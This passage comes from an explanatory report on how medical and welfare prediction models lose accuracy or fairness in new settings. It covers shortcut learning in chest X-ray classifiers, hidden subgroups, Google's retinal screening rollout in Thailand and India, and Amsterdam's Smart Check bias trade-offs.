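|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A model trained only at NIH or only at Mount Sinai did clearly worse at the other hospital. The smaller drops at Indiana could be due to chance, since Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia.

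The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed images, but 0.733 within NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. Because AUC is calculated from pairs of images, the high figure must come from pairs with one image from each hospital.

Those pairs were easy because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Its labeling software also applied the label more readily, including when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

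The team also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

Training rewards a model for using this information. Suppose pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, and let *L* be how many times likelier a given picture of the lungs is with pneumonia than without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the patient has pneumonia are

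*L* × π / (1 − π)

where π is the hospital's prevalence. The factor π / (1 − π) is 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, so the same lungs should get odds about 43 times higher if the image comes from Mount Sinai. For a mixture of these two hospitals, that is the right prediction. An internal test on the same mixture will reward it too.

Zech and colleagues measured how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia by ranking the mixed test images using only the hospital each came from, which gave an AUC of 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking Mount Sinai images higher therefore puts 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without in the right order. About another 25% of pairs are ties, which count half, bringing the total to about 0.86.

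The hospital is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't connected to it in the way users assume. At a third hospital, the same cues don't predict the answer. If every Indiana image looked equally like Mount Sinai's, all the scores would rise together and the AUC would not change. But if the scanner or the token makes some images look more like Mount Sinai's, the model ranks those patients higher for no medical reason.

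To test the mechanism, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every set, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

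The internal AUC rises with the imbalance in either direction, which is strong evidence that the models used the hospital an X-ray came from as a clue. The evidence that this made them worse at Indiana is weaker. All four unbalanced models did worse there than the balanced one, but each Indiana figure is based on 39 cases and has a margin of about 0.09 either way. The original model trained on both hospitals also had a higher AUC at Indiana than within either of those hospitals. Its AUC therefore fell from 0.931 to 0.815 mostly because the internal score was inflated.

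The same problem can occur when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network perfectly distinguished portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colors, which the team noticed only when they looked at the images. Pneumonia prevalence was 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department, so a model could improve its internal test score by identifying the scanner, without getting better at detecting pneumonia.

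Removing a shortcut can help a model work at other hospitals, but only if someone has already thought of that shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained so that its output could not be used to tell whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. The model did better than an ordinary one on images from another hospital. *Drop the shortcuts* cites work by DeGrave and colleagues on COVID-19 detectors that may have relied on a different shortcut, tokens in the image.

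### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Some shortcuts are present at every hospital, so external validation will not reveal them. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a model trained on the same NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

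The radiologist then labeled the test images for drains. The model's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, against 0.87 overall. Some 80% of the cases had a drain. (Measured against the same negative images, that mix would average 0.91, so the three figures must rest on slightly different comparisons. The paper does not explain this.)

Untreated cases matter more because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. A chest drain also means a doctor has already made the diagnosis. A hospital would buy such a model to find patients nobody has diagnosed yet, and 0.77 is the relevant figure for them.

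This is a case of hidden stratification. Breaking down the results by sex, age or hospital would not have revealed it, because the dataset did not record drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspected four causes: the subgroup is rare, its labels are unreliable, its visible signs are subtle, or the model uses a shortcut that works only for other cases. In their hip-fracture example, where the subgroup was both rare and subtle, the model detected 98% of fractures overall but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones.

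Rarity alone, however, does not make a model perform poorly on a subgroup. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled normal or abnormal, metal implants made up 11% of the abnormal cases, yet a model detected them with an AUC of 0.98. For degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%, the AUC was 0.76. Implants are easy to see, while the original labels had missed 40% of the degenerative disease.

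*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in newer models that combine images and text, which can have good overall accuracy and still fail on particular diagnoses.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

A developer who has group labels can try to equalize the errors across groups before release. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the errors stay equal when a model is used at another hospital. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering four tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together) and six training methods. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

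The fairness gap here is the difference between two groups in the rate of the more dangerous error. When the model is detecting a disease, that rate is the share of patients with the disease whom it misses. When it is identifying healthy X-rays, the rate is the share of sick patients it declares healthy.

In Boston, an ordinary model for spotting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Methods that discourage the use of demographic information closed the gap there with little loss of AUC. But for the healthy X-ray task, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups.

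Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC on the outside images in all 16 combinations of task and grouping. Fairness carried over less reliably. In five of the 16, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps outside, and in three more the correlation between the two gaps was positive but weak. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs by sex and race.

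For example, one model trained at Stanford had almost the same rate of dangerous errors, in which it labeled a diseased X-ray as healthy, for women and men there. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

It isn't very surprising that fairness transfers less well than the AUC, because a new hospital can shift where each group's scores fall relative to the decision threshold, and so change the gap between groups, without changing how patients rank. The gap is also a small difference between two error rates, so chance or a different mix of diagnoses can easily change it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* controls for the mix by giving every demographic group the same selection of findings and labels. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so half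 of Yang and colleagues' 16 combinations depend on a single outside hospital system.

Yang and colleagues also compared rules for choosing a model when only Boston data are available. Choosing the model whose internal features carried the least information about patients' demographics led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. This rule is useful to developers, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller gap at any particular hospital.

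### The best average model and the 6% to 75%

Yang and colleagues' AUC result fits a broader pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of varied models and plotted each one's accuracy on internal test data against its accuracy on data from elsewhere. They rescaled the axes to spread out values near 0% and 100%. In several tasks, including classifying everyday photographs and satellite images, the points then fell close to a straight line. For satellite images, internal accuracy accounted for 98% of the variation in external accuracy. Models were usually less accurate on the new data, but their ranking mostly stayed the same.

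The medical dataset, which contains slides of lymph node tissue from different hospitals, was an exception. Models with 95% internal accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a run on the same dataset with 97% accuracy internally, and 79% and 67% at two unseen hospitals.

In January 2026, MIT announced a result from Marzyeh Ghassemi's group that seems to contradict the pattern. Ghassemi told Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The underlying paper is *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The percentages come from seven test sets, not from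 a range of hospitals. The 6% is for models trained to recognize objects in photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches. The figures for tissue slides from two hospitals were 25% and 40%, and the 75% is for chest X-rays.

The team trained 1,800 models on four public X-ray collections to tell images with any abnormality from images with none. They tested every model on 71,433 images from a fifth, the Boston collection, and recorded which images each model got right. They then used a computer search to look for a subset of these images, of a fixed size, on which the models' accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with their internal accuracy. They repeated the search for many sizes and reported the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

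The correlation was 0.85 across all the Boston images. It was −0.97 on a chosen subset of 40,000 images, −0.46 on one of 55,000, and about zero on one of 60,000. The 75% figure comes from the subset of 55,000.

A correlation of −0.46 means that models with higher internal accuracy tended to do worse on those images. It doesn't show how much worse they did, or that the model with the highest internal accuracy came last, so "worst model" is too strong.

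### How both findings can be true

External accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the subset and on the remaining images, weighted by each group's share of the total. If the subset makes up three quarters of the new images, a model with 90% internal accuracy that gets 78% right on the subset and 96% on the rest has an external accuracy of 82.5%. A model with 80% internal accuracy that gets 80% right on the subset and 70% on the rest has an external accuracy of 77.5%. The first model is more accurate overall, although it is two points worse on the subset.

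For the better model to stay ahead overall, the accuracy it loses on the 75% must be less than a third of the accuracy it gains on the other 25%. So accuracy on the line can hold on average while the order of the models reverses on a large subset, but only if the reversal there is small compared with the gain on the rest.

A more serious concern is that the images were chosen after seeing the results. With 71,433 images to choose from, a search can find a subset with almost any pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one set of models and calculating the final correlations with others. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two sets of models had entirely different designs. In random subsets of 55,000 images, the correlation remained 0.84. These checks make it very unlikely that the search merely fitted noise in particular models.

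But the final test used the same images as the search, so it shows that new models fail in the same way on these patients without showing whether the next 71,433 patients will include a similar group. Testing that would require a description of the subset that somebody could apply to new patients. The team found that 68% of the chosen X-rays had a label for "other" pleural disease, compared with 61% of the full set, which is too small a difference to identify the subset. Descriptions generated by AI models, which included "extreme weather conditions" for the sketches, were no better.

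Wrong labels may also explain part of the reversal. More accurate models disagree more often with wrong labels, so mislabeled images produce this pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation because the images that models most often got wrong usually showed no correlation. For the chest X-rays, however, the 7,500 hardest images had a correlation of −0.44. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that errors in the training labels can also reverse the correlation when the data contain many irrelevant features.

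Choosing the largest subset also inflates the percentage. The subset can include many images on which better models do slightly better, because a core of images with a strong reversal keeps the overall correlation negative. The 75% is therefore the largest share the search could include, not an estimate of how many patients a better model would harm.

The evidence still supports the more modest claim that a good average in a new place does not rule out a large group for whom the ranking of models is reversed. In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation "is often" a result of averaging over different kinds of images, but in the published version they softened this to "can be". *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) offers support that does not depend on selecting images, reporting reversals in some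 datasets when the pool of models is diverse enough.

### Searching for weak groups nobody has labeled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described three ways to look for hidden subgroups. Experts can list and label every subtype in advance, which is slow and misses any they forget. They can also study the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but they may overlook a rare pattern. The third way is to have a program sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. Simple clustering worked for the collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error one, but it found almost nothing on the bone and joint X-rays.

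*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents AFISP, a method for patient records that describes groups in terms a person can read. The user supplies a list of traits, such as diagnoses, age and type of admission. AFISP uses these traits to find the fraction of patients with the highest expected model error, and shrinks that fraction until the model's performance on it falls below a chosen limit. It then looks for short rules that pick out these patients, and keeps the rules for groups on which the model does significantly worse than the limit, after correcting for testing many rules.

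The team tested AFISP on a model that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 traits. The model's overall AUC was 0.986. AFISP found 13 groups on which the model did worse. The weakest group was 562 patients with both anemia and nonspecific lung disease, for whom the AUC was 0.81. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by a combination of traits, so a table with one trait at a time would have missed them. Part of the gap is probably because it is harder to tell two sick patients apart than to tell a sick patient from a healthy one. But adding training data from the weakest group improved the AUC for that group.

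An exhaustive search over all pairs of traits found 748 weak groups, many of them overlapping, including AFISP's 13. In simulations with one planted weak group, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83%, but AFISP was much faster with many traits. Neither method can find a group that is missing from the data or depends on an unrecorded trait. All the patients came from one hospital network, so nobody has yet checked the 13 groups elsewhere. But another hospital can check a group described as "anemia and nonspecific lung disease", which it can't do with Salaudeen and colleagues' list of images.

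Images rarely come with a long list of recorded traits, so Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, clustered them by visual features and by the predictions of the model under test. On chest X-rays, they found groups where the model's accuracy was below 60%, which no breakdown by recorded traits had shown. The groups did not match patients' sex, age or ethnicity, and real images have no ground-truth labels to show what the images in each group have in common.

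The most extreme group contained 738 skin images, on which the model was 5% accurate. Only 17 of them showed a malignant lesion. The clustering used the model's own predictions, so it may simply have grouped images that the model wrongly called malignant, and any such group will have low accuracy.

Clustering also depends on which differences between images a network's features capture. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make networks insensitive to differences in how an image was taken. If such a difference causes the errors, the affected images may not form separate clusters.

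Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to keep the groups easy to interpret in *Beyond Metadata* by estimating missing traits, such as age group or image quality, from the image. They use a small labeled sample to correct the estimates. When they used these groups in five existing training methods, worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays rose for four and fell by three points for the other, which had been the best of the five. Someone must also name the traits in advance, so the method would find the untreated collapsed lungs only if "chest drain" were one of the named traits.

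## Diabetic eye screening in Thailand and India

Unlike the X-ray classifiers, which scored every image however poor or unusual it was, Google's retinal screening model can reject an image instead of grading it. When clinics in Thailand began using the model, which had previously been tested on stored photographs, it stayed fairly accurate on the images it graded but rejected more than a fifth of those that nurses took.

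Diabetic retinopathy is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. Specialists grade it from photographs as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow. Half of eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years if untreated. Diabetic macular edema, a related condition, is swelling at the center of the retina. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and its clinics struggle to meet the health ministry's target of screening 60% of these patients each year.

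### Tests on stored photographs

In 2016 Google's researchers tested the model on photographs from 4,997 US patients. At a decision threshold chosen to miss few cases, it caught 97.5% of cases of referable disease (moderate or worse) and correctly cleared 93.4% of people without it, a measure called specificity. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists these figures with the model's other earlier test results, beside its own.

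A test on photographs from Thailand's national screening program followed in 2019. The model had a sensitivity of 97%, compared with 74% for human graders, and a specificity of 96%, compared with 98% for the graders. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* bases those figures on 25,326 "gradable" images. Brant and colleagues report that the whole collection contained 29,985. The accuracy figures therefore exclude about 4,700 photographs, or 16%, presumably in most cases because nobody could grade them.

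### Eleven clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the process that the model was meant to speed up. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to a specialist in batches covering several weeks. The specialist usually replied within another week or two, whereas the model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

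Beede's team at Google visited 11 clinics in two Thai provinces over eight months to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) explains why the model rejected so many photographs. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, designed it to reject any image below a set standard. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. This is mostly covariate shift, as defined earlier, because the photographs were darker and blurrier than the training scans while the disease itself looked the same.

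Under the study's original rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who could not take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing it.

The internet connection also caused delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of the morning. Tests on stored images could not have detected these delays because the images were already on Google's computers.

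Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team then changed the rules so that specialists would review a refused photograph and the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. This saved some patients a wasted journey, but it gave the specialists back part of the work that the model was supposed to do for them.

### What accuracy on gradable images leaves out

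Suppose a model rejects a share *r* of the photographs of people with the disease and has sensitivity *s* on the rest. It then identifies only *s*(1 − *r*) of those people. With the Thai test's sensitivity of 97% and a rejection rate of 21%, it would identify 77% of them.

If the model can't grade a patient's photograph, whether that patient counts as missed depends on what the clinic does next. If the clinic refers all such patients to a specialist, 98% of people with the disease get a referral, slightly more than if the model had graded every photograph as accurately as it graded the others. But a referral only helps patients who see the specialist. If half of the patients with ungraded photographs went, the model or a specialist would identify 87% of people with the disease.

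This safety measure increases unnecessary referrals of healthy people. With a specificity of 96% and no rejected photographs, 40 in 1,000 healthy patients would be referred unnecessarily. If the model also rejected 21% of their photographs and the clinic referred all of those patients, the number would be about 240.

These calculations assume that the model rejects photographs of diseased and healthy eyes equally often. That is doubtful, because it is more likely to reject photographs of older patients and of eyes with cataracts or other clouding. The assumption is also hard to check, because when specialists can't grade a photograph either, somebody has to examine the patient to find out whether there was disease.

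### The prospective study in Thailand

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) reports accuracy results from live screening at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The patients were adults on the national diabetes registry who were due for screening. The researchers excluded anyone already diagnosed with advanced disease, anyone who had had laser treatment or retinal surgery, and anyone with another retinal disease that needed referral, which left 7,651 people. Regional specialists checked every image as a precaution.

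The model detected sight-threatening disease (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular edema) with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The specialists who checked the images had a specificity within 0.1 percentage points of the model's, but caught only 84.8% of cases. The reference standard was the consensus of a separate panel of retinal specialists.

The 95% interval for the model's sensitivity runs from 87.1% to 95.0%. This is about as wide as 200 cases would give, so the study provides less evidence about missed disease than its 7,651 patients suggest. The study also referred 31.5% of its patients, including those with refused photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with suspected disease. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of images refused at 8% to 39%, presumably the range across sites. A single national refusal rate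 would have been a poor guide for clinics at either end of that range.

Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, accept the accuracy results but note that the study did not show that patients were more likely to attend a referral appointment, or that specialist care would be available if they did. They add that the national program's usual graders are not retinal specialists. Pairing the model with those graders could give a different specificity.

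### Routine use in India

Brant and colleagues studied the model after it had screened about 600,000 people in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, mostly without researchers watching. About once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, they drew a random sample of about 400 images from all the sites using the model. The published results cover 4,537 patients, one photograph each, from 45 sites run by Aravind Eye Hospitals. Three US ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and the study kept only the photographs on which all three reached a consensus. The random sampling is a strength because nobody could choose cases that made the model look good, but the consensus rule makes the results look better by removing the photographs that experts find hardest.

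Sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4% for severe or proliferative disease, compared with 95.9% and 94.9% for all sight-threatening disease. The team also reports a "clinically important miss rate" of 0% for severe disease, meaning that all 146 patients with it qualified for a referral.

That 0% depends partly on the clinics' rule of referring patients whose photographs the model could not grade. The model graded four severe cases as only moderate, which was still enough for a referral. Four misses and a sensitivity of 97.0% imply about 134 graded cases, so the model must have rejected about a dozen of the 146 as ungradable. It therefore recognized about 89% of all the patients with severe disease as severe.

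Even if the model missed none of 146 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2%, by the rule of three. Brant and colleagues estimate that the program has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease. At that scale, a 2% miss rate would leave about 450 people without a referral. The study did not track which patients attended after referral.

The model rejected 947 of the photographs (20.9%) as ungradable, more than the 674 in which it detected moderate or worse retinopathy. The ophthalmologists considered 596 ungradable, so a specialist could read at least 351 of the rejected photographs, over a third, which supports the Thai nurses' complaint. Clinic staff partly remedied the problem by taking up to three photographs of each eye and, if all of them failed, dilating the pupils with drops and trying again.

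The model also refused 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients, a much larger difference than between men (22.2%) and women (19.5%). A table of sensitivity by age would not show this difference in refusals if it covered only graded images. The 45 sites had 146 severe cases in total, or about three per site, which is far too few to measure sensitivity at any one of them. There is also little evidence about young patients. *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) notes that most tests use groups with an average age of 50 or more, and that the sheen of a young retina can look like disease.

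### Does the agreement show that prior testing works?

The table shows the main results for the same family of models. The 2016 row gives results at two thresholds, and the 2019 Indian row gives the range across two eye centers and two versions of the model.

| Test | Patients | Disease counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, US, stored images | 4,997 | Referable | 90.3% or 97.5% | 98.1% or 93.4% |
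| 2019, Thailand, stored images | 7,517 | Referable | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| 2019, India, prospective | 3,049 | Referable | 88.9–93.0% | 92.2–97.8% |
| 2022, Thailand, live screening | 7,651 | Sight-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| 2025, India, routine use | 4,537 | Sight-threatening | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The figures are close, as Brant and colleagues say, but the later studies count a narrower range of disease, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The figures show no fall like the one in the original Epic model's AUC.

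Careful preparation is a plausible reason. The training images came from three Indian hospitals as well as the United States. *Performance of a Deep-Learning Algorithm vs Manual Grading for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019) describes a prospective external validation that Google and its partners ran in India before wide use. One of its two sites was Aravind, the hospital group that went on to use the model. The test data were therefore unusually similar to the field data, which is when test results should hold.

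But the figures would have stayed close even with less preparation, because the model rejects some photographs. If it rejects those least like its training data, its accuracy is measured only on the ones it handles best. When conditions get worse, it rejects more photographs, while its accuracy on the rest may barely change. Similar sensitivities in two settings are therefore weak evidence that a model works as well in the second, unless the rejection rate has also stayed the same. The rejection rate was the problem in Thailand, and it was still about a fifth in India. HealthExec, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that images from Indian field clinics were often too poor for a diagnosis.

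Another system, from the Singapore Eye Research Institute, faced a larger change in conditions and had a weaker filter for ungradable images. It was developed on photographs that experts took in hospitals, with the patients' pupils dilated. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested it on 11,199 people across India, whom minimally trained field workers photographed at home with handheld cameras and no dilating drops. The system found 62.7% of referable disease, and under 30% of its referable grades were correct. It also accepted about 35% of the ungradable images. The two products differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the value of prior testing, but this result makes it harder to argue that retinal photographs are simply an easy case.

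Independent tests of other products support the same conclusion. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven systems on the photographs of 23,724 US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Another comparison tested eight systems approved for sale in Europe on routine screening data from North East London. Each system's results typically varied by less than two percentage points across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, but the share of people with no visible disease who were flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4% across systems.

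Google's model had provided more than a million screenings by March 2026, according to *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026). Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large study of any approved eye-screening AI after deployment. Most of their team came from Google, its sister company Verily, and Aravind, so an independent replication would be useful.

### How typical is this? A review of 171 studies

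Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, pooled 171 studies of medical AI that was approved or in clinical use, covering 209,772 patients. AI was right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3% when the patients came from the country or city where the model was developed. Elsewhere, AI was right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .45). The two AI averages come from different models, diseases and patients, and the review did not follow each model from the place where it was developed to a new one. Evans's commentary on the review reports the figures correctly but is wrong to describe the fall from 82.9% to 74.1% as a drop in "the AI model's own accuracy".

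The clinicians' figures help a little with this problem. Within each study, the AI and the clinicians judged the same cases, and the clinicians did almost as well in the second group as in the first. If the second group's cases had simply been harder, the clinicians should have done worse too, unless different things make a case hard for a model and for a doctor.

Although the 2.2-point gap is not statistically significant (P = .45), AI and clinicians may still differ. The P value implies a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from AI being roughly 8 points worse than clinicians to 4 points better. By the same method, AI's change from a 5.6-point lead at home to a 2.2-point deficit elsewhere is a little over two standard errors. Chance would be unlikely to produce a change that large if the studies were independent, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some may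 share a model or a dataset. Clinicians also averaged 77.8% across all studies, which is higher than their average in either group. This is impossible if the two groups include every comparison, so either some comparisons are in neither group or a figure is wrong.

The pooled accuracy figure, like any single accuracy figure, mixes missed disease with false alarms, and it leaves out refused inputs unless each study counted them. The distinction between "home" and "elsewhere" is geographical, so it is only a rough guide to distribution shift. Google's model would count as foreign in India, even though Google trained it partly on Indian images. A chest X-ray model moved between two hospitals in one city would count as at home, regardless of any shortcuts it had learned.

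The evidence is thinnest for the countries where a shortage of specialists makes AI screening most attractive. The review found no studies from low-income countries, and only about eight of the patient groups came from lower-middle-income countries such as India. In those groups, AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2% (P = .48). With so few studies, the 5.5-point gap could be due to chance or could reflect a serious shortfall, though Chen and colleagues treat it as rough parity. Brant and colleagues' results don't show which it is, because they compare the model with an expert panel's agreed grades, not with local clinicians reading the same photographs.

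## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: fair in testing, biased the other way in use

Amsterdam built Smart Check to predict which welfare applications deserved an investigation. The city could check the model only against its own staff's judgments, whereas researchers can check a medical model against a laboratory value or a panel of specialists. The city found bias in Smart Check and corrected it, but when it tried the model on live applications, the errors fell more heavily on the groups the original bias had favored.

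Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's existing process, in which a caseworker read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay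 it back.

In the city's public description of the model, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement employee checks whether a flagged application deserves investigation, another investigates it, and a third, from a different department, makes the decision. A flag therefore did not automatically lead to rejection.

### Learning from past investigations

Smart Check calculated a separate score for each of 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and added up the scores, so staff could see how much each input contributed. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) point out in *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that it is still hard to explain how the model arrived at the score for a single input. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that can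 stand in for them, such as postal codes. Applications with a total risk score above 0.56 went to investigators.

The model was trained on the results of 3,400 past investigations. The label, "worth investigating", was an employee's opinion, and the city admitted that it left room for subjective interpretation. If staff tended to judge one ethnic group's paperwork more harshly, the model would have learned to associate that group with more errors.

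The training data also had labels only for people whom somebody had chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The innocent people in the data were therefore mostly people who had looked suspicious until an investigator cleared them. The data contained few ordinary applicants whose papers raised no questions, although they make up most of the applicants in real use.

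### Who did the first model treat worse?

The city first tried the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women.

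Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and its results from the city, published these rates for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate: wrong flags among people not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags among people flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
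| False positive share: wrong flags among everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

By the false discovery rate, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because its flags were wrong about them more often. By the other measures, it treated non-Dutch applicants worse. The last three rows all count the same wrongly flagged people but divide them by different totals:

false positive share = false positive rate × share not worth investigating = false discovery rate × share flagged

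The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants. These wrongly flagged applicants made up 43.88% of the 40.3% who were not worth investigating and 33.33% of the 53.04% who were flagged. Working backwards from such percentages for each group shows that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch cases had the label "worth investigating". A flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right partly because more people in that group had the label.

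Even a model with the same error rates for both groups would produce this disagreement. Suppose it flagged 50% of the people worth investigating and 33% of the others, whatever their nationality. Then 43% of its flags for Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 31% for non-Dutch applicants.

When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot have the same false positive rate, sensitivity and false discovery rate in all of them. Lighthouse Reports compares this to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That is a little too strong, since a more accurate model can reduce several gaps between groups at once.

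The city chose to equalize the false positive share across groups. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear an equal share of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate because, in its view, that rate measured the model's efficiency and reflected too little of the effect on vulnerable groups.

If 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants are worth investigating, equal false positive shares require a false positive rate about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still be more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position.

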